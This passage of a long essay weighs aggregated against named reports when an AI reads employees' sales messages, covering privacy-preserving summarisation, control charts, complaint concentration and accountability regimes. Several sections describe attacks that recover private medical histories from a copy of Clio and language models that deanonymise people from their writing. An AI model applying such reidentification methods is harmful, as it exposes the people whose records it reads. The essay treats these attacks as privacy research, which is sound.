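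It would also have far fewer cases to group. Dividing 168 flagged people into groups of at least 25 would produce at most six descriptions, and groups of at least ten would produce at most 16. The real number would be lower because some groups would fall below the minimum. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding rare behavior, even when one case could have serious consequences.

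A description can protect privacy and still be unfair. In 2026, Anthropic let three outside research groups design studies with Clio, which it had renamed Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that a badly worded question can put conversations into misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations.

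Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that the model's descriptions of conversations sometimes "assume the worst". If a question asks for a problem in every conversation, the model will find one, however small. It may describe a correct answer as overconfident because it has no caveats. A firm that asked "How did this employee depart from our values?" would get a departure for everyone, including employees who had followed those values. The question should allow an answer that means "nothing notable".

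Anthropic also advises against using the sizes of these groups to measure how common a behavior is. Two runs on the same data produce different groups, and the accuracy tests in the original paper covered conversation topics rather than judgments about behavior. The firm would therefore take its numbers from a detector with known error rates and use the descriptions only to explain those numbers.

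Clio can also produce something close to a named report. When Anthropic uses Clio to look for misuse, the company turns off the minimum group size and the audit, and a small number of authorized staff can link the results to accounts. Anthropic used it to find and remove a network of automated accounts that produced search-engine spam. Tamkin and colleagues say Anthropic takes no automatic action based only on Clio's groups. A firm with the same software could switch from themes to people just as easily, so employees would have to trust the firm's access rules as well as its method.

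### Summaries with a formal guarantee

Tamkin and colleagues did not apply differential privacy to Clio because its descriptions are free text, which makes a formal guarantee difficult. Urania, the system from Liu and colleagues at Google, avoids this problem by never giving the conversations to the model that writes the final text. It groups the conversations with a noisy clustering method and drops groups whose noisy size is too small. Another model then picks up to five keywords from a fixed list for each sampled conversation. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts, and the writing model receives only the most frequent keywords.

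The guarantee costs a great deal of detail. Liu and colleagues measured how many of the topics in ordinary summaries also appeared in the private ones. The totals below add up the epsilons for every step, including the choice of the keyword list:

| Total epsilon | Topics covered |
|---|---|
| No noise | 91% |
| 17 | 72% |
| 14 | 46% |
| 8 | 27% |
| 5 | 8% |

The number of groups fell from about 3,700 at the weakest privacy setting to 300 at the strongest. Even the strongest setting has an epsilon of 5, which means a summary could raise a colleague's suspicion of Dana from 4% to 86%. The guarantee covers only one conversation, so a person with several has less protection.

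In one example, a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian. The ordinary summary was about support for the Russian language, while the private one was about "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". Language model judges still preferred the private summaries in 62–70% of comparisons. This is weak evidence of quality, because a model that scored the summaries separately gave both kinds less than 1.4 out of 5 on average. A values report this vague might describe a missing seal warning as "customer communication and product information", which nobody could act on.

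*Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, 2026) describes a system that measures known themes but does not search for new ones. Someone writes a list of concepts before the system reads any protected records. The system gives each person a limited amount of weight to spread over the concepts, then totals the weights for each concept and adds noise to the totals. The leading concepts and their noisy totals form a "semantic plan". A language model turns the plan into prose, and a checker rejects any draft with a number, comparison or concept that the plan doesn't support.

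At the firm, the list might include "the template had no space for defects" and "the seller gave the warning by phone". If each person has one unit of weight, the firm can publish totals for the whole list at an epsilon of 1, with noise of about 1.4 people on each total. The method works well for an explanation that applies to 60 people but badly for one that applies to three. Because the list stays the same, the firm can compare one quarter with the next, which is difficult with Urania's changing groups.

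The losses are different from Urania's. The report can mention only causes on the list, so if the list has no entry for instructions from a superior, the sales director's order to keep quiet about the seal will never appear. Because each person's weight is limited, Dana's six omissions may count no more than someone else's one. The checker compares the prose only with the plan, so if the AI has misread the messages, the summary will repeat the mistake.

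### Tests of what summaries leak

Summaries leak private details most easily by quoting the source text. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) created 3,000 artificial conversations and planted traceable strings, such as invented email addresses, in about 60% of them. The software grouped the conversations and summarized each group by quoting examples from it. Of the 52 groups that contained planted strings, 50 had at least one in their published summary.

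Mehta then required at least 25 conversations per group and removed text that looked like an email address, phone number or similar identifier. The leaks fell to zero, and the number of published groups fell from 54 to 32. The filter also searched for strings that resembled the planted ones, so the zero is weaker evidence than it seems. Mehta notes that such filters miss descriptions that identify someone without a name or number. A summary of sales messages could easily include one, such as "the account manager who took over the pump contracts in May".

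Clio doesn't quote conversations, but its privacy layers can fail too. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio that contained invented medical conversations. They recovered the medical history in up to 65% of cases, and their method was almost always right when it gave an answer. The automated audit missed major leaks. It often treated an age, a gender and a common symptom as harmless because each was harmless alone, although together they pointed to one person.

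The attack worked less often on larger collections. With the Claude models and 100,000 conversations, it succeeded in about 2% of cases. That is reassuring for a service with millions of users, but less so for a firm with a few thousand relevant messages.

Urania resisted the attack better than Clio's audit did, even at an epsilon of 25, where the formal guarantee is close to worthless. At an epsilon of 50, the attack was fully reliable again with one of the four model families. Kairouz also helped develop Urania, so an independent replication would be useful.

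Annamalai and colleagues told Anthropic about the weakness before they published. They report that Anthropic acknowledged the general risk, questioned how practical the attack was, and described possible defenses such as better filtering and tighter access. In its appendix, Anthropic argues that an outsider would have to interfere with a study without knowing its question or dates, and that each study takes a random sample from a very large number of conversations.

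Anthropic also commissioned an outside audit of the data from its 2026 studies. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London had two weeks to identify users from the published descriptions. They identified nobody, though they did link one description to a popular open-source project. Anthropic didn't consider this a privacy violation, but it plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially.

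Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit does not rule out their attack, because it did not cover outside researchers, or people close to them, who might abuse what they know about a study. Both results can be true, since the audit is good evidence that someone who only reads the published descriptions will struggle to identify anyone, while the attack shows what a more active opponent might do. An employer has less reason to feel reassured than Anthropic, because the employer's own staff write the records, know when the quarter ends and may know exactly what the AI looks for.

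### Recognizing a colleague from a comment

Many reports quote a few comments word for word because quotations are more convincing than summaries. Removing names protects the writers less than it once did. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, gave language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for personal facts such as location, age and occupation. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time.

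More recent systems can identify people from facts about them. Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, used language models to match anonymous online accounts with other profiles of the same people. The models found up to 68% of the true matches, with 90% of their proposed matches correct, while the best older method found almost none.

Neither study tested single comments from a workplace, and one comment contains much less information than a long posting history. But the online systems had to search among thousands of people, while a manager who reads a comment from Team 14 has ten candidates and years of their emails to compare it with. If the comment comes from a sales message, the manager can find the sender without AI by searching the mail archive for the exact words.

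Having the AI rewrite the comment defeats that search and hides the writer's style, but it keeps any facts that fit only one person. The firm can test for this before it publishes by giving a language model each description and the staff list and asking whom the description is about. If the model picks the right person from a team of ten much more often than 10% of the time, the descriptions are too specific to publish.

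## Telling a systemic cause from an individual one

A report that protects every employee's identity can still leave managers unsure whether to rewrite a template or talk to a salesperson, because the right remedy depends on the cause. A systemic cause, such as a sales target that penalizes people for mentioning defects, would produce the gap between stated values and practice no matter who held the job. An individual cause, such as carelessness or greed, would no longer be present if the person left.

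The argument for aggregated reports rests on three premises:

1. Most divergences come from working conditions.
2. Conditions show up as patterns across many people, which an aggregated report can capture.
3. Names distract managers from conditions.

If all three were true, the firm would lose little by leaving names out.

### The person approach and the system approach

The premise about working conditions owes much to the psychologist James Reason, who contrasted two ways of explaining mistakes in medicine and other hazardous work in *Human error* (2000). In the person approach, investigators attribute a mistake to the forgetfulness, carelessness or recklessness of whoever made it, and respond with retraining, discipline or shaming. In the system approach, they expect people to make mistakes, and look for the conditions that made one likely and the reasons the safeguards didn't catch it.

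Reason calls the mistake an active failure and the weakness behind it a latent condition. Nearly all accidents involve both. If Dana Reyes forgets to mention the leaking seal, that is an active failure, and a renewal template with no space for defects is a latent condition. Reason compares safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, whose holes must line up before harm gets through. At the invented firm, the slices might be the product sheet, the template and the manager who approves quotes, and disciplining Dana would not fix the weaknesses in any of them.

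Reason traces even latent conditions to decisions by designers, procedure writers and senior managers. The sales director's order to say nothing about the seal was a systemic cause for the team, because anyone in Dana's job would have received it, but it was also one person's decision.

### Where the 90% and 94% figures come from

Reason cites a finding that about 90% of quality lapses in aircraft maintenance were blameless. In a foreword to the Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), Reason similarly writes that only around 10% of the actions that contribute to bad events are judged culpable. W. Edwards Deming, who wrote about quality in manufacturing, attributed 94% of problems to the system, an estimate based on experience rather than measurement (quoted in Arthur, *Deming Says*).

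None of these figures shows that 90% of departures from a company's values are systemic. A mechanic who forgets a bolt after a sleepless night may be blameless, but a rested colleague would have remembered it. Mechanics also gain nothing by forgetting bolts, whereas a salesperson who hides a defect may earn a commission.

Research on unethical choices gives a more mixed picture. In *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels*, a meta-analysis of more than 30 years of studies, Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño (2010) found support for theories that trace unethical choices to the individual, the moral issue at stake and the organization's environment. They concluded that these choices have several causes at once. *The who, when, and where of unethical choices*, a related conference paper, lists some of the individual factors, including moral reasoning, job satisfaction and Machiavellianism (a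 readiness to manipulate others). The 2010 analysis also found that several factors predicted people's actions better than they predicted their intentions, which suggests that some unethical acts are impulsive. The analysis doesn't establish that most divergences come from conditions, and the researchers call for more studies that test the different influences together.

A single divergence can have both kinds of cause. Suppose the sales target raises each employee's chance of leaving out a warning from 1% to 4%. Among 2,000 staff, the expected number who break the commitment rises from 20 to 80, so 60 of the 80 cases would not have happened without the target. Yet 96% of staff under the same target keep the commitment. The target explains why the total rose, but something about Dana may explain why she left out the warning and her neighbor didn't. Few conditions would make everyone in a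 job diverge, so a systemic cause is usually one that makes divergence more likely for whoever holds the job.

### The substitution test

To judge a single case, safety investigators imagine replacing the person with a well-motivated, equally competent and comparably qualified colleague, and ask whether that colleague could have made the same error in the same circumstances. If so, the person is probably blameless and the investigators should look at the circumstances. The person's peers should answer the question, because they know what the job is like.

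In the decision tree that the Global Aviation Information Network reproduces from Reason's earlier work, investigators apply the substitution test only after asking whether the person intended the harm, had taken drugs or alcohol, or had knowingly broken a workable rule. They then ask whether the person has a history of unsafe acts. Even a long history isn't conclusive, because the person's task may be unusually easy to get wrong.

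Hospital staff may use NHS England's *Being fair tool* (2025) after a patient safety incident only once an inquiry into the wider system has begun and has raised concerns about someone's conduct. They start with the substitution test, which checks whether colleagues would have acted the same way. If so, the inquiry returns to the system unless there are still signs of recklessness, willful neglect or malice. If not, NHS England asks whether the person had the same training as their colleagues and proper supervision.

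The firm's AI could partly answer this question from records. Suppose five colleagues sold the same pump with the same template. If 25 of their 30 orders also lacked a warning, Dana did what most people in her position did. If only two of the 30 lacked one, the template can't be the whole explanation. The comparison works only if the colleagues' circumstances were similar, and the AI may have no record that Dana alone was covering for two absent teammates.

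A bigger weakness is that the test can excuse a whole group. If everyone on a sales team hides defects because everyone else does, each of them passes. The test is still useful for finding the cause, since replacing one member would change little. But passing doesn't make the conduct acceptable, which is why the NHS tool has an exception for recklessness and malice.

### How a control chart marks one person out

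A shared condition shows up as a pattern only if the report groups people by it. If a few people in each of 60 teams use the same faulty template, each team's count rises slightly and none looks unusual. Grouping the counts by template would show the problem. The analyst then has to decide whether someone with a high count is part of the pattern or an exception to it.

Walter Shewhart, an engineer at the American manufacturer Western Electric, worked on the same problem in factories. He separated the variation built into a process from variation with a particular, identifiable source. Deming later named these common-cause and special-cause variation, as IT Revolution recounts. Common causes require changing the process, while a special cause requires looking for what was different in that case.

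The control chart is the tool for separating the two. *Bristol, Shipman, and clinical governance*, by Mohammed, Cheng and colleagues, brought it to doctors' attention. Like a funnel plot, the chart has a control limit on either side of the average, and Shewhart placed these limits three standard deviations away. Mohammed and colleagues explain that a point outside the limits suggests a special cause.

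Suppose 30 account managers use the template with no space for defects. Each took 20 orders for products with known defects, and on average two of the 20 lacked a warning, or 10%. If chance alone decided which orders those were, the limit would be:

standard deviation = √(20 × 0.10 × 0.90) = 1.34

upper limit = 2 + (3 × 1.34) = 6.02

Dana's six omissions are three times the average, and a manager would probably want to speak to her, but six is just inside the limit, within the range that the process produces by itself. Berwick (1991), in *Controlling Variation in Health Care*, warned that misreading random noise in this way lowers quality and reliability.

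Seven omissions would be outside the limit. An ordinary account manager has about a 0.24% chance of reaching seven, so the chance that at least one of the 30 will reach it by luck is 7%. If the firm charted 2,000 people this way, it should expect about five false alarms. Even a real special cause may not be the person's fault. Dana may stand out because she is the only one who sells the pump, and the pump's product sheet doesn't mention the seal.

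The chart also can't show whether the average is acceptable. Suppose the director's instruction applied to all 30 account managers and each left out the warning on about 12 of 20 orders. The limits would be about 5.4 and 18.6, so nobody with a typical count would stand out, although 60% of orders lacked a warning. The chart would flag someone who kept the commitment by ignoring the instruction and warning nearly every buyer, because their count would fall below the lower limit.

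One of Mohammed and colleagues' case studies shows that an unusual individual result and a systemic failure can occur together. Too many children died after heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary in England between 1984 and 1995. According to *Healthcare scandals and the failings of doctors*, the public inquiry focused on the high death rates of two surgeons, and the medical regulator found both guilty of misconduct. But the inquiry, which called its report "not an account of bad people", also found that the hospital had ignored its own data and that its hierarchy had prevented open discussion.

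### How concentrated misconduct is

Naming people may distract readers from the conditions that led to the harm. Reason observes that blaming a person is more satisfying than blaming an institution, and that it suits managers to separate the person's act from the institution's responsibility. In the Post Office Horizon case, faults in shared software looked like many separate acts of dishonesty. But if a few people cause much of the harm, leaving out their names withholds useful information.

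*A case for revisiting peer review* recounts how doctors had this argument decades ago. Berwick attacked what he called the Theory of Bad Apples, the belief that quality comes from finding and removing bad practitioners. The Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, replied that 5–10% of physicians were incompetent or otherwise problematic, and that removing the extreme cases could improve the whole profession.

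Some of the best evidence that complaints are concentrated among a few people comes from Australia. Bismark, Spittal and colleagues (2013), in *Identification of doctors at risk of recurrent complaints*, collected 18,907 formal patient complaints against 11,148 doctors. About 3% of all practicing doctors had drawn 49% of the complaints, and 1% had drawn a quarter. Past complaints predicted new ones. Of doctors with a third complaint, 38% got another within a year, as did 97% of those with ten or more.

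Chance explains only part of this concentration. Judging by the study's figures, between a fifth and a quarter of doctors had received at least one complaint, and the average across all doctors was 0.4 or 0.5 complaints. If complaints had been distributed at random, the 3% of doctors with the most would have received about a sixth of the total, but the actual share was 49%.

The type of work explains some of the rest. In a later Australian study, *Identification of practitioners at high risk of complaints to health profession regulators*, surgeons drew 112 complaints a year per 1,000 practitioners and general practitioners drew 75, compared with an average of about 17 across all the health professions studied. After Bismark and colleagues adjusted for specialty, age, sex and location, doctors with five earlier complaints still had six times the risk of those with one. But the researchers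 counted doctors rather than patients treated, so a very busy doctor could look worse than a careless one. The researchers also could not tell which complaints were justified.

### Why removing people may change little

Chance can produce much of an apparent concentration of complaints among a few people. Chalfin and Kaplan (2020), in *How Many Complaints Against Police Officers Can Be Abated*, studied 11,283 Chicago police officers and 2,566 complaints about their use of force over five years. The top 2% of officers drew 26.2% of the complaints, which makes them look 17 times as likely as other officers to attract one. But there was only about one complaint for every four or five officers, so a minority of officers had to account for all of them. When the researchers assigned the same complaints to officers at random, the top 2% still drew 18.3%. Relative to other officers, the real top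 2% were only about 1.6 times as likely to attract complaints as chance alone would make them appear.

They then tested what would happen if the department removed its worst-rated officers. They ranked officers hired between 2000 and 2007 by the complaints from their first 18 months, replaced the top 10% with officers from the middle of the ranking, and tracked total complaints over ten years. Complaints about force fell by 6%. Freethink's *It's not enough to remove "bad apples" from police forces* reports that ranking officers on their first five years increased the reduction to 16%, though those officers would already have done five years of harm.

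Part of the reason is that early complaints predict later ones only moderately well. Of the 2% of officers with the most force complaints in the first 18 months, fewer than a fifth were in the top 2% over the next ten years. Replacement officers also draw complaints. An officer at the 90th percentile of the early ranking drew 2.76 force complaints in the following ten years, while the median officer drew 1.67, so replacing such an officer with a median one would prevent about one complaint a decade.

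Another Chicago study makes a stronger case for removal. According to the American Economic Association, Rozema and Schanzenbach found that the 1% of officers with the most civilian allegations generated almost five times as many payouts in civil rights lawsuits. Replacing those 120 officers with average ones would have saved the city more than $6 million between 2009 and 2014. The two results are compatible because a small group can cause some of the costliest cases without causing most of the complaints. Chalfin and Kaplan also left out any deterrent effect on other officers, which might be larger than the effect of the removals.

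If every employee at the firm had the same 4% chance of diverging each quarter, management could replace all 80 people who diverged and still expect 80 the next quarter. If the same 80 people were responsible every quarter and their jobs played no part, replacing them could remove almost the whole problem. A single quarter's total is the same in both cases. Repeated flags on the same people across quarters would favor the second explanation, but only after someone had ruled out repeated detector errors and jobs that make divergence more likely.

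### What a team's rate can't reveal about its members

The ecological fallacy is drawing conclusions about individuals from a figure for their group. If 30% of a team of ten left out warnings, it doesn't follow that each member leaves out 30% of warnings, or that any particular member left out even one. The team's rate shows what each member did only if it is 0% or 100% and the detector made no mistakes.

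The fallacy can also lead a firm to the wrong cause. Suppose 20% of staff leave out warnings in teams with many new hires, compared with 5% in teams with few, and management concludes that new hires need training. But the new hires give every warning. The omissions come from experienced colleagues, who rush their own quotes because they have to check the newcomers' work. The firm should give the experienced staff more time instead. The difference between the teams is real, and a report with no names could show its source by separating new from experienced staff within each team.

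### Two teams with ten incidents each

Teams A and B at the firm each have ten people, and each sent out ten quotes without a required warning. Every member of Team A sent one, while a single person in Team B sent all ten. An aggregated report that counts incidents gives both teams the same figure, so a manager would probably order the same training for both. But Team A may need a new template, and nine members of Team B need no correction.

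The simplest extra statistic is the number of people involved. A concentration index gives more detail. One common version squares each person's share of the incidents and adds up the results:

| | People involved | Largest share | Concentration index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 10 | 10% | 0.10 |
| Team B | 1 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Ten incidents spread by chance | 6.5 on average | usually 20–40% | 0.19 on average |

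Chalfin and Kaplan's work shows the need for the benchmark in the bottom row. If ten incidents were spread by chance among ten people, someone would have three or more six times out of ten, so a manager has little reason to single out a colleague with three. Chance would produce Team A's perfectly even split less than once in 2,700 tries, so something must be spreading the incidents evenly, perhaps a rota that gives each person one pump order a quarter.

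Team B's index of 1.00 doesn't prove the person is at fault. If one member handles all the team's pump orders, anyone else in that job might also send ten quotes without a warning. So the report should compare each person's omissions with the number of orders they handled that needed a warning, and calculate the benchmark from those orders.

### What a concentration index leaks

In a small team, the index reveals much of what leaving out names was supposed to protect. A value of 1.00 means that one person accounted for every incident, and colleagues who know who sells the pumps can identify that person. Team A's 0.10 shows that all ten members left out a warning. Values in between can be just as revealing. With ten incidents, an index of 0.82 is possible only if one person had nine and another had one, so the person with one knows that a colleague had nine.

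Replacing the number with a label such as "spread out" or "concentrated" reveals less, but a manager who reads "concentrated" will start looking for the person. Differential privacy doesn't solve this problem, because a useful index for Team B must change a lot when that one employee's records are removed. No report on a team of ten can provide strong differential privacy and also reliably show that one member is responsible.

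The firm can instead publish the index's findings for a larger group, such as how many of its 200 teams had most of their incidents from one person, without listing the teams. Each employee can change that count by at most one, so at an epsilon of 1 the noise would be only about 1.4 teams. If the count is about 5 of the 60 teams with several incidents, leaders should start with templates and targets. If it is about 50, they should consider individual causes too, though they still won't know which teams to visit.

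The firm could also test for a systemic cause by looking at job changes, without publishing names. It could take every post with a high omission rate whose holder left, and check whether the rate stayed high under the new person. A fall alone would not be enough to blame the old holder, because unusually high rates tend to fall anyway when luck played a part in them, so the firm would need to compare these posts with similar ones whose holder stayed. If the rates fell equally in both groups, the job is the likelier cause, and if they fell much further under new holders, the people probably mattered. The AI would have to link records to individuals to make this comparison, but the published result would be just two averages.

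## The case for naming individuals and how sure one must be

A firm may redesign a job after seeing two averages, but it can't learn from them whom to ask about the pumps. One reason to name people is that the firm can hear an explanation, correct a habit or impose a penalty only if it knows who left the warning out or told others to. Another is that when the firm publishes only a pattern, every reader can assume it describes other people. A department head who learns that 4% of staff broke the commitment on known defects will probably agree that this is regrettable but expect another department to deal with it.

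The argument doesn't require most divergences to have individual causes. Even a faulty template has an author, and someone has to fix it.

### The problem of many hands

It is hard to hold any one official morally responsible for a government's decisions, because so many officials contribute to them in so many ways. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands. Companies have the same problem, and each person involved can blame the others. For example, an engineer didn't mention the leaking seal on the product sheet, someone designed a template with no space for defects, the sales director told the team to wait for the lawyers, a manager approved the quotes, and Dana Reyes sent them.

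People usually respond by blaming whoever is at the top or the whole organization. Thompson argues that both responses distort the idea of responsibility, and prefers to judge each person by a causal and a volitional test. Under these tests, people are responsible to the extent that they contributed to the outcome and did so without being ignorant or under compulsion. Each test has matching excuses, such as "it would have happened anyway" and "I didn't know", and someone has to decide whether each excuse holds.

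Dana contributed to the missing warnings, but the director's order partly excuses her. The engineer may not have known that salespeople relied on the sheet. The director acted knowingly and freely. Thompson's approach therefore supports naming people, most clearly the director, whose name never appears in the sales messages.

Some philosophers go further than Thompson, arguing that a group can be responsible for an outcome when none of its members is. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, think such conclusions are too quick. In later work, they distinguish a responsibility void, where nobody is responsible for the outcome, from fragmented responsibility, where different people are responsible for different features of it. Responsibility in the pump case looks fragmented. The engineer is responsible for the product sheet, the director for the silence, and Dana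 for not objecting. A report that named only Dana would misdescribe this as badly as one that named nobody.

### What the buyers and the rest of the team are owed

Six customers who bought a pump without knowing that its seal leaked have an interest in learning what happened and in knowing that it will stop. The firm can do much of what it owes them without naming anyone. It can warn them, replace the seals and pay for any damage without deciding who was at fault. But it can't find out what the seller knew, or which other buyers that person dealt with, unless somebody at the firm can trace the orders to a seller. This is a good reason for an investigator to have the name, but a weaker reason to give it to every manager who reads the report.

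Dana's colleagues have an interest too. If a report blames Team 14 and only one of its ten members left out warnings, the other nine share a bad reputation they didn't earn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* lists how to hold a group responsible without being unjust to members who did not cause the harm among the main disputes about blaming groups. An aggregated report can therefore also accuse innocent people, though each of them comes under less suspicion than a named person would.

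Naming one of ten people clears the other nine only if the name is right. If the report names Dana because a colleague used her mailbox, it wrongly clears that colleague.

### Prosecutors who reward names

Some institutions already require names. US prosecutors may treat a company more leniently if it cooperates. Under the Department of Justice's *Principles of Federal Prosecution of Business Organizations*, a company gets no credit for cooperating unless it identifies everyone involved in or responsible for the misconduct, whatever their seniority. A company that declines to find out who was involved gets no credit, but one that tries in good faith and fails may still get some. The greatest credit generally goes to companies that, among other things, attribute facts to specific sources "rather than a general narrative".

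In March 2026, the Department of Justice released its first department-wide policy on corporate criminal enforcement, which excludes antitrust cases. The department will decline to prosecute a company that reports its own misconduct, cooperates and corrects the problem, unless there are certain aggravating circumstances. To earn this leniency, the company must cooperate fully, which includes giving prosecutors the relevant facts about all the individuals involved, according to a summary by the law firm Debevoise, *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026).

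An aggregated report could not meet this demand. But the policy covers crimes, and many departures from a company's values break no law. A name a company gives to prosecutors is also only a lead, because the department instructs them to check the company's information against their own investigation, and they still have to prove a case in court. A manager with a list of 168 names has no duty to check the information or prove anything.

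The demand took its modern form in the 2015 Yates Memo, named after Sally Yates, then deputy attorney general. Her successor, Rod Rosenstein, relaxed it in 2018. *The Department of Justice Is Turning Back the Clock on Corporate Accountability* (Tokar, 2019) recounts Rosenstein's admission that prosecutors had not always enforced the policy strictly, because doing so would have delayed settlements and wasted resources. In 2021, the department restored the requirement to identify everyone involved.

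The memo seems to have made little difference to how often prosecutors charged individuals. Garrett (2019), in *Declining Corporate Prosecutions*, counted settlements in which a company avoided conviction by accepting conditions. From 2001 to 2014, prosecutors charged individuals alongside 104 of 306 such settlements, or 34%. A program for Swiss banks then produced many settlements in 2015 without any individual charges, which lowered the share for 2015 to 2018 to about one in six. In 2017 and 2018 the share was 32%. Tokar, also using Garrett's research, reports 20% for 2012 to 2014 and 24% for 2016 to 2018, and Garrett sees no meaningful change.

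These figures measure charges, not conduct, so they can't rule out that the memo made some executives more careful. But they give no evidence that it did, and the threat of prosecution behind it has since weakened. Wiggins and Palma's *The white-collar defence lawyers with nothing to do* (2026) reports that white-collar prosecutions fell in 2025 to their lowest level in about 40 years. TRAC's *White Collar Crime Prosecutions for June 2026* (2026) counts 428 new cases that month, 18% fewer than a year earlier.

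Supporters of naming need not rely only on deterrence. Beale (2016), in *Corporate Criminal Liability and the Yates Memo*, argues that the memo was new in recognizing that individual accountability has a second function, whether or not it deters anyone or reforms a company. On that view, a salesperson who knowingly hid a defect should answer for it even if no other salesperson hears about the case.

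### A name attached in advance

British financial regulators require firms to assign responsibilities to named people before anything goes wrong. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, introduced for banks in 2016, each senior manager has a written statement of their duties, and the firm keeps a map of who manages what. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) traces the idea to a parliamentary commission, which wrote that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere" and found that senior bankers had avoided blame for the financial crisis by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions.

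The *Guidance on the duty of responsibility* from the FCA, the UK's conduct regulator, explains that regulators can act against a manager when the firm breaks a rule in the area they manage, but only if the manager failed to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in their position.

The invented firm could copy this by appointing an owner for its quoting process. A report might then state that 60 renewal quotes went out without a warning and that the head of sales operations owns the template. This names someone but makes a different claim from "Dana Reyes left out the warning". The owner's responsibility comes from an appointment, so it doesn't depend on who was using a mailbox that day. The report's claim also rests on a count of many quotes, which the firm can correct for the detector's errors. The owner may still have done everything reasonable, and the report should leave that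 question open.

This weakens the premise that everyone can disown a result when the report describes a pattern without naming anyone. If someone is responsible for addressing the pattern, that person has a reason to act, and the report doesn't need to name any salesperson.

#### Whether the regime changed conduct

In the Prudential Regulation Authority's evaluation, 94% of the senior managers surveyed saw positive changes in behavior, and about 95% of firms reported a positive effect. These figures are weaker evidence than they appear, because respondents were describing their own conduct to their regulator. Reid also points out in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that the 120 firms surveyed were less than 10% of the financial institutions concerned.

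The interview evidence is more mixed. For *Accountability in UK Financial Services* (2024), Hickman and Brener interviewed senior people in the industry. Several thought that managers now made decisions more conscientiously, and some had noticed clearer records of how they made them. Others described managers who called in lawyers or avoided risk to protect themselves. The interviewees disagreed about whether the small number of enforcement cases meant that the regime had failed. Hickman and Brener's full article, *The Senior Managers and Certification Regime in UK practice and global context* (2025), concludes that the lack of enforcement matters little except for the signal it sends.

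Australia introduced a similar regime for banks in 2018. *Does executive accountability enhance risk management and risk culture?* (Sheedy and Canestrari-Soh, 2023) combined a survey with 41 interviews at 15 organizations and found that executives felt more accountable and worked more diligently. An earlier summary of the research, *Banking anti-misconduct rules bring bosses into line* (Canestrari-Soh, 2021), reported less groupthink in committees and little evidence of excessive fear or stress. But the regime began during several banking scandals, which would have made executives more careful anyway.

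None of this work compares the change in misconduct after the regime began with the change at similar firms outside it. The work does support the modest claim that people take more care over decisions they know they are responsible for. That benefit comes from assigning responsibility beforehand, so a quarterly list of suspects might not produce it.

The UK is simplifying the regime. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) sets a target of halving the regime's burden while keeping individual accountability. The government plans to take the certification of less senior staff out of primary legislation and let firms make some senior appointments without prior approval. The FCA's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime review* (2026) made a first set of changes, most of which took effect on 24 April. The rest need legislation, and the bill had its first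 reading on 19 May, according to the law firm HSF Kramer.

### Who ends up on the list

The strongest practical objection to naming individuals is that organizations tend to name people of the wrong rank. In *The Corporate Criminal as Scapegoat*, Garrett found that most of the 414 people whom US prosecutors charged alongside corporate settlements between 2001 and 2014 were middle managers, and only 26 were chief executives. The cases were also weaker than one might expect after a company had admitted wrongdoing. The article's abstract reports that 15% ended in acquittal or dismissal and that only 42% of those charged went to jail.

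The French lawyer Laurent Cohen-Tanugi thinks the bias is structural. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Laurent Cohen-Tanugi on Scapegoating in Corporate Crime Cases* describes a hypothetical company whose senior management discreetly directs misconduct that lower managers carry out. The company's investigation then produces evidence against the lower managers. Prosecutors get people they can charge and the company gets a settlement, so both have an interest in charging the lower managers.

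Discipline inside banks shows a similar tendency. In a speech reported by Money Management's *When bank executives escape punitive pay cuts*, the chairman of Australia's banking regulator gave multiple examples of banks that cut junior employees' pay without always making matching cuts for the executives above them. In Britain, Simmons & Simmons' *PRA Report* counts 16 notifications to the Prudential Regulation Authority about breaches of its conduct rules by senior managers in about four and a half years, against 104 about certified staff. There are probably many more certified staff, which weakens the comparison, but 16 notifications is still very few for some 7,850 approved senior roles.

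An AI that reads sales messages would add to this bias, because the director who gave the order sent no quotes. The firm should therefore not name any salesperson until someone has checked for an order from above. If the firm wouldn't name the director on equally good evidence, it would be unfair to name Dana.

### What people stop reporting

Naming people can also reduce what an organization learns about itself. The best evidence comes from hospitals and aviation, where safety depends on people reporting their own mistakes.

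In a 1996 study, Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School compared medication errors in eight hospital units, expecting the better-led teams to make fewer. The better-led units recorded higher error rates, and the highest rate was about ten times the lowest. An observer who did not know the rates found that staff in some units talked openly about mistakes while staff in others feared blame. The most likely explanation is that the open units recorded a larger share of their errors, though eight units are too few to confirm this.

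That fear appears to be common in US hospitals. In the 2018 survey results from the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, covering more than 600 hospitals, only 47% of answers to the questions about blame were favorable, the lowest score for any topic. On average, 55% of staff had reported no safety events in the previous year, though some of them may have had nothing to report.

A 2001 change in Danish law came closer to an experiment. It protected aviation staff from punishment for most mistakes that they reported, and kept their reports confidential. Denmark's air traffic control service received 980 reports in the first year under the new law, up from 15 the year before. The law also made reporting compulsory, so the promise of no punishment can't account for the whole increase. Even so, staff had clearly left almost all incidents unreported under the old system.

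Naming people can also distort the aggregated report. The firm's AI doesn't need anyone to confess, but it does depend on what people write. Suppose that once the firm starts naming people, half of the 80 who leave out warnings move those quotes to the phone. The detector now catches 36 of them instead of 72, and still wrongly flags 96 others. The flagged share falls from 8.4% to 6.6%. If the firm applies the Rogan-Gladen correction with the old error rates, its estimate falls from 4% to 1.9%. Management would conclude that naming had cut the problem in half, although nobody's conduct toward customers had improved.

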